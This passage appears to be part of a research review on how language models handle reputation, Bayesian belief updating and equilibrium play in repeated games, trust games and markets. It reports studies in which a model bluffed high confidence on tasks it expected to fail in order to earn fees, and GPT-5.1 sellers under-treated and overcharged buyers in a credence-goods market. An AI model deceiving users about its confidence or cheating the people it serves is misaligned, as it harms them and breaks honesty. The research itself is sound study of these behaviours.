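Affonso describes the Gemini pattern as consistent with an explanation of why people cooperate in dilemmas of known length, given by Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). In their model, one player, Column, is self-interested, and everyone knows it. The other, Row, is probably self-interested too, but Column sees a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat.

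Their proof scales the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 per round and mutual cooperation is worth 1. Defecting against a cooperator earns *a* > 1, and cooperating against a defector earns *b* < 0.

If an ordinary Row ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not, Column learns that Row is ordinary, and Row loses its reputation as a possible tit-for-tat player. By backward induction, both then defect for the rest of the game and earn 0.

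Column has a reason to cooperate at first. Suppose *n* rounds are left and Column believes Row is playing tit-for-tat with probability *q*. Column can cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. This strategy earns *n* against a tit-for-tat player. Against an ordinary player, it leads to at most one bad round, with payoff *b*, so Column can expect at least *qn* + *b* overall. However small *q* is, this total becomes large if the game is long enough.

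A tit-for-tat player's total always stays close to its partner's, because it defects in the round after its partner does. So an ordinary Row who imitates tit-for-tat also does well, earning at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*. Defecting first earns at most *a*, and only once. Imitation is better as long as more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*) ÷ *q* rounds remain.

The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on Column's initial doubt but not on the length of the game. The kind of doubt also matters. In a second version of the model, the players are unsure whether the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation can then be sustained only if each player has this doubt about the other, and even then there are also equilibria without it.

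Ten rounds is very short for this theorem. In Affonso's standard dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 3 points, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 5 and being exploited 0, which makes *a* equal to 2 and *b* equal to −0.5. If Column initially sees a one-in-ten chance of facing tit-for-tat, the proof rules out defection only while more than 63 rounds remain. It covers the first round of a ten-round game only if Column is at least 86 per cent sure of facing tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may well last longer than they guarantee. But they do not solve play near the end, which they describe as very complex and which makes up nearly all of a ten-round game.

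### Who should defect first

The last two rounds are simple enough to work out. In round ten, ordinary players defect. An ordinary Row knows that Column will do so whatever happens in round nine, and so has nothing to gain by cooperating in round nine. **In the 1982 model, a player who has been faking tit-for-tat stops at least one round before the end.**

Column, by contrast, may gain from cooperating in round nine, because a real tit-for-tat player will repay it with cooperation in round ten, which Column can then exploit. Against such a player, Column earns 3 + 5 = 8 points by cooperating and then defecting, and 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting twice. Against an ordinary Row, who defects in both rounds, the same two plans earn 1 and 2 points respectively. Cooperating in round nine is therefore worthwhile if the chance that Row is playing tit-for-tat is at least one third.

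The player who cooperates through round nine and defects in round ten is therefore Column, who thinks the partner may be a genuine reciprocator. If each side suspects the other of being a tit-for-tat player, one player can be in both positions at once, and the required chance is then between a third and a half. In either case, Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fits confidence in its partner better than it fits pretending to be a reciprocator.

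If the initial doubt is small, that confidence has to develop during the game. As in the lending game, either some of the ordinary players break off early, which makes the rest look better, or cooperation ends sooner for everyone. Both imply that cooperation declines before round ten. Gemini 3 Pro shows little sign of this, with cooperation at 59, 54 and 54 per cent in rounds seven to nine. Opus 4.6 declined more over the second half of the game, but had no final drop.

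A sudden fall does fit one special case mentioned by Kreps and colleagues, in which Row is certain to play tit-for-tat and defection should appear only in the last round. Several of the programs that Gemini 3 Pro met played tit-for-tat or something close to it, and eight rounds are enough to notice the pattern. Cooperating until round ten and then defecting is the best possible play against tit-for-tat, and a model can find it without considering what its opponent believes about its type. The programs had no such beliefs, but Gemini 3 Pro knew only that it was playing "another player", so it may still have been trying to influence what its opponent believed.

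In round ten, the Gemini 3 models switch from using words about trust to using words about defection. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that is about to defect will naturally write about defecting. Over all rounds, Gemini 3 Pro used the word "trust" 3.8 times per thousand words and Opus 4.6 used it 3.9 times, yet only Gemini 3 Pro defected at the end. A trace from round three that contained a plan to defect in round ten would be much stronger evidence.

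### A rule, a single step of reasoning, or a plan

At least two other processes would produce the same moves. The model could be following a learned rule to defect in the last round, or it could be using a single step of backward induction, which accounts for there being no round after the tenth but not for how its partner will reason from the same fact.

Changing the payoffs of the last round would help to distinguish models that follow a rule about last rounds from models that work out the consequences. Suppose that, only in round ten, cooperating pays more whatever the partner does. A model following the rule will defect anyway and lose points, while one that works out the consequences will cooperate in round ten and, since its partner will too, may as well defect in round nine. Another test is to announce that the partner will certainly defect in round ten. Cooperating in round nine then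 earns nothing later, so a model that connects the two rounds should defect in round nine as well.

Neither test shows that a model cooperates to build a reputation. Showing that requires an experiment that removes the chance to build one. James Andreoni and John Miller ran such an experiment with people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They controlled whether subjects could build a reputation and varied how likely subjects thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. The responses strongly supported the sequential equilibrium prediction. A version for language models could compare ten rounds against one partner with ten rounds against strangers who see no record, and then vary the announced share of tit-for-tat players. A model that cooperates to build a reputation should cooperate less with strangers than with a single partner,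 and should keep cooperating for longer when the announced share of tit-for-tat players is higher.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models in a different game, one that can distinguish habit from calculation. Six players started with 40 units each and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a disaster might wipe out everything the players had kept. In the last round, reaching the target might depend on a player's own payment, or the others' usual payments might be enough.

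Alibaba's Qwen3-235B paid nothing in the last round 93 per cent of the time, both when the target depended on its payment and when the others' payments would suffice. It almost never stopped paying earlier, even when the pool had already reached the target and further payments were wasted, so it seems to have followed a rule about last rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing 2 per cent of the time in the first situation and 53 per cent in the second, so it was evidently responding to the state of the pool.

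Luna's calculation could also backfire. When six copies played together and were slightly ahead of schedule before the last round, the group reached its target in only 27 per cent of 26 games, because too many of them left the final payment to someone else. Groups exactly on schedule, which needed every payment, reached it in 92 per cent of 99 games.

A model can also play the last round like any other. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested older open models from the Qwen 2.5 family in a ten-round public goods game. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. Teo concludes that the model recognises a kind of game and recalls a suitable level of cooperation, without reasoning from its position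 in the game. He suggests that only larger models may be able to defect at the end. Even a much stronger model may not do so, as was the case with Claude Opus 4.6.

### When any round could be the last

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each match could end after any round, with a probability stated in the prompt, so players could not use a rule that depended on knowing which round was the last. The payoffs were the same 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, played against each other and ten fixed strategies, and the more successful players increased in number after each of five phases. The table gives the models' cooperation rates in per cent.

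| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 |

With these payoffs, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection is worthwhile if play has at least a one-half probability of continuing. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted consistently with this threshold each time. GPT-4o Mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to. In one trace it noted the 75 per cent chance that play would end but chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust". It died out in that tournament, while Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

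Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote about the length of the game far more often than GPT-4o Mini. When the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending, Gemini mentioned its length in 146 of the 148 traces in a coded sample, and GPT-4o Mini did so in 3 of 10. When the chance was 25 per cent, Gemini cooperated in 63 per cent of the moves where it mentioned the game's length and in 82 per cent of the others. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the reasoning drives the decision. They also argue that a model could not have memorised the answer because the opponents and the length of play were unpredictable. This second argument is weaker, because a model could have learned to defect in games that will probably end at once without having seen these particular matches.

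Even so, the result is better evidence that models look ahead than a drop in cooperation in round ten, because there is no special round for them to recognise. However, each tournament ran only once, and the two chances of ending, 25 and 75 per cent, are far apart. Several runs with chances just above and just below one half would show whether a model weighs the future or only sorts games into long and short ones.

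### Planning ahead with an unknown partner

In a trust game, a player who looks ahead may risk some money early to find out what the partner is like. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025), models played the sender for ten rounds, with $10 to send or keep in each. The receiver was a program that always returned the same share of what it received, and the sender saw the average amount returned so far and the number of rounds left.

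Li and colleagues scored each model by its earnings as a fraction of what it could have earned if it had known the program's rule. The table shows the models' scores when the prompt told them to maximise profit. The last column gives the score for never sending anything.

| Share the receiver returns | o1-mini | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Sending nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
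| Half | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

OpenAI's o1-mini did no better than a player who never sends money. In one trace, it described the ten-round game as "one-shot" and predicted that the receiver would keep everything. Because it sent nothing, it got no evidence that this was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 began with the same textbook argument, but then considered sending a small amount to test the receiver and sending more if some of it came back. This approach lost a little money against the receiver who returned nothing and earned much more against the other two.

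The instruction to maximise profit was partly responsible for the failure. When told to be helpful instead, o3-mini scored 0.98 and 0.96 with the two receivers who returned money. It seems to have treated "profit-maximizing" as a reason to apply the solution for a one-round game. In earlier runs with GPT models, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between announcing the number of rounds left, omitting it and saying that the game might end at any time, which further suggests that some models ignore how many rounds remain.

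DeepSeek-R1 was learning whether to rely on a partner, which is a different skill from building its own reputation. The program followed a fixed rule, so the sender could not have earned better treatment.

### Cooperation changes from one version to the next

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues questioned chatbots in the winter of 2023–24 for *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025). They found that ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more in a six-round trust game than in a single round, but Google's Bard did not. Like Akata and colleagues' results for GPT-4, these findings are weak evidence about current models, because Affonso found large changes even between successive versions of the same product.

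Cooperation fell across OpenAI's Mini models, from 50.3 per cent of the time for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso presents these as opposite trends, but the larger models did not show the same patterns. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, while Google's rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

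A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in a negotiating agent could therefore have been surprised by the agent's behaviour. Affonso overstates the difference, though, in writing that the newer model defects 33 times as often. GPT-5 Mini defected 94 per cent of the time, less than double GPT-4o Mini's 50 per cent. The factor of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

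Some of the differences between models come from their opponents. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 30 percentage points less than the company's larger models. But it played against other language models as well as programs, and its partners had cooperated in the previous round only half the time. If they had cooperated as often as Opus 4.6's partners did, Haiku would have cooperated about 14 points more, judging by how it responded to its partners' moves. This estimate is rough because a partner's cooperation also depends on how Haiku treated it.

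The choice of test matters at least as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time in Affonso's games and about 80 per cent of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's two longer tournaments. For GPT-4o Mini, the figures were about 50 and 87 per cent.

The wording of the goal made a large difference to the newer models that Huynh and colleagues tested. Four of the five paid into the pool even when there was no risk of a disaster, so every unit they paid was a loss. Neutral wording did not change this. Most reduced these payments when told that only their own final payoff mattered, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high. Several of the others correctly answered separate questions about which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but then kept paying much the same amount as before.

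## Inferring an opponent's type: how far models' beliefs follow Bayes' rule

Several of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested could work out which strategy would earn more but did not play it. Sequential equilibrium requires both correct beliefs and the best move given those beliefs, and a bad move does not show whether the beliefs or the choice was wrong. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured beliefs and choices separately.

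The study tested three mid-sized models whose weights are public: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. Each played three games with important hidden information. The first was a repeated game with two moves, A and B, and randomly drawn payoffs. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer. The second was a simplified poker game with three players and 20 cards. The third was The Chameleon, a party game in which one of four players does not know the secret word and tries not to be found out.

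### What a probe can read

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations just before it moves and converts it into a probability, for example that the opponent is of the first type. The experimenters know the true type, so they can look for the weights that predict it best. Sobotka and colleagues generated 4,000 repeated games, fitted the probe on 65 per cent of them, chose its settings on another 15 per cent and tested it on the rest. They call the probe's output the model's internal belief. To get its stated belief, they showed the model the same history and asked it directly.

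Models' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the team could not use an ordinary probe and relied on a cruder measure. By this evidence, models come closer to correct beliefs, the first requirement of sequential equilibrium, than their answers suggest. Trust scores like those in *When Agents Lie* may therefore miss some of what a model has inferred.

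The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe learned from thousands of games and the model answered without any practice. The probe might also do the inferring itself, so Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the raw history and payoffs. This formula did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A, which takes little more than counting, but it was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type. The model must therefore have done part of the work of identifying the type before the probe read its activations.

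### When the evidence takes several steps to interpret

The team then made the inference harder in three stages, each with two possible types of opponent. In the first, the prompt stated how often each type played A, and the model only had to compare these rates with the history. In the second, each type behaved differently in red and blue rounds, so the model had to keep separate counts. In the third, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, and the model had to work out how a player with those payoffs would act. A lender in Camerer and Weigelt's game has the same problem, since honest and opportunistic borrowers differ only in their payoffs.

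With the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time in the first stage and less than 65 per cent in the second. In the third, accuracy levelled off or fell further, in some cases almost to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline.

Part of the drop in the third stage may reflect weaker evidence. In the paper's sample prompt for the first stage, the two types play A 28 and 63 per cent of the time. In its sample for the third stage, the payoffs imply rates of about 51 and 70 per cent, which are harder to tell apart. After eight rounds, a perfect Bayesian who began with even odds would identify the type about 85 per cent of the time in the first-stage sample and 72 per cent in the third-stage sample. Weaker evidence is less likely to explain the drop in the second stage. In the sample for that stage,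 one type plays A in 82 per cent of red rounds and the other in 5 per cent, so a careful observer would need only a few red rounds to tell them apart.

The larger models played best in the third stage, even though their beliefs were worst there. When Sobotka and colleagues stated the payoffs in all three stages, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94 per cent of the time in the third stage and Qwen 86 per cent, both higher than in the first. The team suspects that the models reacted directly to the history and the payoffs without working out the opponent's type. If so, an experimenter cannot infer correct beliefs from good moves alone.

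### One update by hand

Bayes' rule is easiest to check with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one type divided by the probability of the other. After each move by the opponent, the log-odds should change by

log [P(move | first type) ÷ P(move | second type)]

whatever the observer believed before. Take the sample prompt in which the first type plays A 28 per cent of the time and the second 63 per cent, and suppose the observer starts at 50 per cent for each. The log-odds are then zero. If the opponent plays A, they should change by log(0.28 ÷ 0.63), or −0.81 in natural logarithms. The odds of the first type fall to 0.44 to 1, a probability of 31 per cent. If the opponent plays B next, the change is log(0.72 ÷ 0.37), or +0.67, and the probability recovers to 46 per cent.

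Suppose a model's belief in the first type falls only to 40 per cent after the first A. Its log-odds have changed by log(0.40 ÷ 0.60), or −0.41, half the change Bayes' rule requires. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, across many games, between the changes in a model's log-odds and the changes Bayes' rule requires. It equals 1 if the two always move in proportion, and 0 if they are unrelated.

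A model that always made half the correct update would still have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale of the updates. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the best-fit line of the model's updates against the correct ones, which would be 0.5 for this model and 1 for a perfect Bayesian. Neither measure tests whether the model started from a sensible prior.

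In the early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs. Coherence then declined for both, and for internal beliefs it was below half its initial value by round ten of the repeated games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope started near 1 and then fell, so it was still updating in the right direction but by too little.

Under-reacting to evidence in later rounds may do little harm against an opponent who never changes, because the early rounds have already revealed most of what there is to learn. It would matter more in the lending game, where repayments become informative only from round four, because a lender that updated well at first and sluggishly later would under-react to the informative repayments.

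### First and last impressions

Against a fixed opponent, a Bayesian needs only the number of As and Bs, not their order. But when Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on Llama's activations in round 15 to recover each of the opponent's earlier moves, the difficulty depended on the round in which the move was made. The first and latest moves were the easiest, and the probes recovered them almost perfectly after about 20 passes through the training data. Moves from the middle rounds took the most training.

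Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end. Suppose that a reliable partner cooperates 80 per cent of the time and an exploiter 40 per cent, and that an observer starts with even odds on which type it faces. Each cooperative move then doubles the odds that the partner is reliable, and each defection divides them by three. If the partner cooperates in the first two and last two of eight rounds and defects in the four between, the odds should fall to 16 to 81, a 16 per cent chance that the partner is reliable. If the observer gives the middle rounds half their proper weight, the odds become 16 to 9 and the chance 64 per cent, so the partner can profit from four defections and still seem more likely than not to be reliable.

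We don't know how much weight Llama gave to the middle rounds, because a move that is hard to recover from the activations may still influence the choice. Sobotka and colleagues did not test an opponent who tried this trick. Giving the middle rounds too little weight would be a serious weakness in a lender, since a single default in the middle of the game should end all trust in the borrower.

### Good beliefs, poor moves

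Sequential equilibrium also requires players to choose the best action given their beliefs, and the three open models did worse on this second requirement. For 1,000 repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the payoff each model would have received by playing the best response to its own internal belief. This payoff was higher than the model's actual payoff in about 95 per cent of games.

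That figure exaggerates the problem a little. It is based on the probabilities that the model gave to each move, so a model that chose the best response 99 per cent of the time would still count as falling short. But the result held when only the model's most likely move was counted, and the losses were large. Llama's play achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Responding optimally to its internal belief would have secured 96.2 per cent of the rest.

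Many of these mistakes can't have come from wrong beliefs about the opponent. When payoffs are drawn at random, half of all games have a move that is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, A yields 4.2 or 4.4 points and B yields 9.6 or 7.9, so a model that plays A has failed to compare the payoffs correctly.

Some of the errors came from the letters used to label the moves. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labeled B. The bias toward the letter A remained even when B was listed first.

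Sobotka and colleagues also pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associates with a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play towards what it would have been against that opponent in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The belief therefore has a weak effect on the move. Writing the belief into the prompt changed play much more and reduced the bias towards A, but did not reliably raise payoffs.

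Some of the apparent mistakes in the repeated games are easier to defend because the standard prompt described a repeated game in which players might adapt, although the opponent's strategy was fixed. A model that gave up points in one round to influence later ones would have been reasoning sensibly from the prompt, but the scoring would have counted this as an error.

The design also kept either player from building a reputation, because a program generated both players' past moves at random and the model chose only the next one. Unlike an opportunistic borrower, the opponent had nothing to gain from appearing to be a different type. A model that passed every test in the repeated games could therefore still be fooled by a borrower who repays in order to default later.

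### Models that reason before they answer

The open models had to reply at once with a single letter, which is not how people normally use the strongest models. Sobotka and colleagues therefore repeated the tests of stated beliefs with three commercial models released between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered immediately, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out their reasoning first. The team could not measure these models' internal beliefs because it had no access to their activations.

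The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They also did better with red and blue rounds than without them, as a good observer should, because the extra strategies make the two types easier to distinguish. GPT-5.4 mini did worse with those rounds, as the open models did. The second-stage failure therefore seems to come from a limit on what a model can infer without writing anything down.

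Reasoning reduced the decline in coherence but didn't eliminate it. The coefficient and the slope still fell during the game for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though more slowly than for the others. The preference for particular letters mostly disappeared.

GPT-5.4 mini also came much closer to acting on its beliefs. A best response to its own stated belief would have earned a higher payoff in only 8.5 per cent of trials in games with two moves, and in 28.1 per cent in games with three. Sobotka and colleagues report this comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unclear how well the reasoning models act on their beliefs. The reasoning models updated their beliefs clearly better than the open models did, and the 95 per cent figure should not be applied to them.

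### A proof that reasoning agents reach equilibrium

Kang (2026) is more optimistic, claiming in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that models can reach a Nash equilibrium without special training. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own strategy.

The theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which players see every move. If, in the long run, every player accurately predicts how play will continue and responds almost optimally to its predictions, then for any margin ε > 0, play will almost surely come within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium after some finite time and stay there. In this approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

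Kang proves that players predict accurately if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and no player rules out in advance anything that can happen, a condition called a grain of truth. The theorem also doesn't cover some games that have no stable pair of definite moves, such as rock-paper-scissors.

For the second requirement, Kang assumes that a model picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plays the best response to that hypothesis, rather than maximising perfectly. The expected loss, as a share of the range of payoffs, is at most the probability that two such picks would differ. If the model gives one hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the loss is at most 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²), or 18 per cent. If it is 99 per cent sure of one hypothesis, the loss is at most 2 per cent.

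This loss disappears in the long run under further assumptions. The model must have a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one. The evidence must eventually rule out every listed strategy that calls for a different response from the true one, and the model must carry out the plan it selects.

The proof applies to agents that meet these conditions, and there is little evidence that language models do. Kang relies on earlier research in which models learned from their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way when the environment was stable. Sobotka and colleagues found that coherence fell as games went on, which makes that research less reassuring because the theorem is about long-run behavior. Their results don't refute the theorem, since slow updating could still lead to accurate predictions eventually. The open models seem unlikely to meet the requirement of nearly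 optimal responses, because they often failed to choose the better of two moves. Whether the reasoning models meet it is largely untested.

Even if models met every condition, the theorem would be of little help in understanding reputations in short games, because it sets no limit on how long convergence takes. The lending game lasts eight rounds. Nash equilibrium is also a weaker standard than sequential equilibrium. In the chain-store game, the chain threatening a price war in every town and every rival staying out is a Nash equilibrium, even though the chain would not carry out the threat in the last town. Sequential equilibrium excludes this because it requires each move to be the best one available when the player has to make it.

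Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, playing each other in five games. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round. The prompt described a cooperative plan and told each copy to expect its partner to follow it. Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model answered directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, which Akata and colleagues devised, it predicted its partner's next move and then chose its own. In the third, it named the strategy its partner seemed to be following, and a simulation found the plan that would earn the most against that strategy.

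In rounds 190 to 200, the pairs almost always followed the cooperative plan with the third procedure and never did with the first two. The table gives the percentage of these rounds in which they followed it, and also covers a harder version in which each player had to learn its payoffs from noisy results.

| Game | Simulation, payoffs stated | Direct answer, payoffs learned | Predict first, payoffs learned | Simulation, payoffs learned |
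|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Shop promotions | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Seller and buyer | 100.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

The simpler procedures usually settled on some equilibrium. When the payoffs were stated, both scored 100 per cent in nearly every game by a looser standard that also counted the equilibrium of a single round, such as mutual defection. The exception was the game in which a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy it. In that game, the model scored zero even by the looser standard when it answered directly, which means that in every late round the buyer either bought a bad product or refused a good one.

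The third procedure's success supports the theorem less than it appears to, because the prompt listed possible strategies and strongly suggested which one to expect, and the simulation searched for the best response. The model mainly recognised its partner's strategy. This agrees with Sobotka and colleagues, who found that the open models would have earned more if something else had turned their beliefs into moves. A developer could build such a step into an agent, but an agent without it should not be expected to perform as well.

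### The closest tests of reputation with a hidden type

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about economic reasoning, lists both Bayes' rule and sequential equilibrium among 64 skills that a rational agent should have. A model can recognise the right answer to such a question and still play differently, so a good score would not show that it uses these skills in a game.

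*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) reports the closest experiment. An agent is offered a series of tasks and reports either high or low confidence in each. The user then either pays the agent to do the task or does it herself. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones want only to earn fees. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and she sees whether it succeeds at a task only if she hires it.

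Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are easy for the agent, and that half of all agents are strategic and always report high confidence, while the rest report truthfully. The user then expects high reports on all 60 easy tasks and on 20 of the 40 hard ones, so 75 per cent of the high reports she expects are for easy tasks. If she trusts such reports, a strategic agent has an incentive to bluff in the last period, just as an opportunistic borrower has an incentive to default on the last loan.

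Arghal and colleagues solved the two-period game and proved that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent was honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so lying would be safe. A strategic agent may also have reason to report low confidence in a task it could do. It gives up a fee, but may look more honest or avoid a failure that the user would see.

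They then had a language model play the agent, telling it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Even so, it did not always bluff in situations where a strategic agent always would in equilibrium. It bluffed more when future fees mattered less, whether its reputation was fragile or secure, though it should have done so only when its reputation was fragile. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model underestimated both the user's willingness to hire it and the strength of its own reputation. They inferred these beliefs from its reports, so something else, such as a trained reluctance to lie, could also explain some of its restraint.

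As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test in which language models play the lending game or the chain-store game with a hidden type and researchers compare their moves and beliefs with sequential equilibrium. Arghal and colleagues studied an agent with a reputation to protect, and Sobotka and colleagues studied observers whose opponents had no reputation to protect. Combining the two would be fairly simple, because an open model could play the lender against programs that follow the equilibrium strategies of honest and opportunistic borrowers, and researchers could measure its beliefs after every round.

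A probe trained to predict the borrower's true type from the first three rounds would show an unchanged belief even if the model had become more trusting, because repayments in those rounds reveal nothing about the type. Researchers would have to train the probe on other games, in which early repayments do reveal the type, and then check whether its reading rises in this one.

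## Markets, public records and gossip: does a visible history discipline agents?

Every lender in Camerer and Weigelt's game saw everything the borrower had done. Records elsewhere usually have gaps, so a buyer may know only their own past dealings with a seller, and a stranger may know only what other people say. A record can discipline an agent only if others read it and treat the agent differently as a result, and the agent expects them to. Researchers have tested whether records discipline language models using buyers' own experience, a public history that a program compiles, and gossip.

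### Sellers who know more than their buyers

A driver who pays for a new gearbox often can't tell, even afterwards, whether the old one needed replacing. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, set up a market for credence goods in which copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acted as four sellers and four buyers.

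In each round, every buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers know which. A thorough treatment costs the seller $6 and solves both big and small problems, while a cheap treatment costs $2 and solves only small ones. Each seller posts a price for each treatment. A buyer pays whether or not the treatment works, and receives $10 if it does. A buyer who dislikes all the offers can stay out and collect $1.60.

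A seller can cheat in three ways:

- Under-treatment is giving the cheap treatment for a big problem.
- Over-treatment is giving the thorough treatment for a small problem.
- Overcharging is giving the cheap treatment and billing for the thorough one.

The thorough treatment always works, so a buyer who still has the problem afterwards knows that the seller under-treated them. Over-treatment and overcharging are much harder to detect, because the problem is gone and the buyer never learns how big it was.

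A seller who cares only about profit earns the most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. This treatment cures half of the buyers, so buyers earn an average of $5 minus that price. Because prices are whole dollars, a buyer who expects this should buy only if the higher price is $3 or less.

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each version of the experiment. In one, each seller kept the same label throughout, so a buyer could remember who had cheated them. In the other, the labels changed every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else. All the agents knew there would be 16 rounds, so by backward induction the labels should make no difference.

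The table compares how often, in per cent, GPT-5.1 and human sellers cheated. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, which used almost the same game. The prompt told "selfish" GPT-5.1 sellers to maximise their own payoff and gave "default" sellers no goal.

| Sellers | Under-treatment, anonymous | Under-treatment, identifiable | Overcharging, anonymous | Overcharging, identifiable |
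|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 64 | 79 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1, default | 99.8 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | 100 | 100 | 99.4 | 95.4 |

Human sellers cheated somewhat less when buyers could recognise them. Selfish GPT-5.1 sellers hardly changed. Default sellers under-treated less but seem to have overcharged more. The increase in overcharging is uncertain, because when Erlei and Meub analysed what sellers intended to do to all four buyers, including those who went elsewhere, overcharging was about two percentage points lower when sellers were identifiable.

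### What the buyers lost, and why

Erlei and Meub also report large effects on buyers' income. With selfish sellers, the four buyers together earned $160 over the 16 rounds when sellers were anonymous, but only $55 when they were identifiable. With default sellers, buyers' income rose from $103 when sellers were anonymous to $184 when they were identifiable. The buyers would have earned $102 together if they had stayed out of the market for the whole game.

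These differences seem to come in large part from how many buyers had big problems. Selfish sellers always under-treated, so they cured only buyers with small problems, and the share of buyers with big problems can be calculated from buyers' average income and the average price. It was about 31 per cent among buyers who dealt with anonymous selfish sellers and 52 per cent among those who dealt with identifiable ones. If half had had big problems, as the design intended, buyers would have earned about $79 with anonymous selfish sellers and $67 with identifiable ones. The same correction for default sellers gives about $41 and $71. After the correction, being able to identify sellers slightly lowers buyers' earnings when sellers are selfish and raises them when sellers are default, but in all four cases buyers would have earned more by staying out.

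The buyers entered anyway because they looked at how high the prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave sellers. This is clearest in a version of the market where sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, which ruled out overcharging. Sellers then earned more from the treatment with the larger markup over cost, so buyers could work out from the prices which treatment sellers would prefer.

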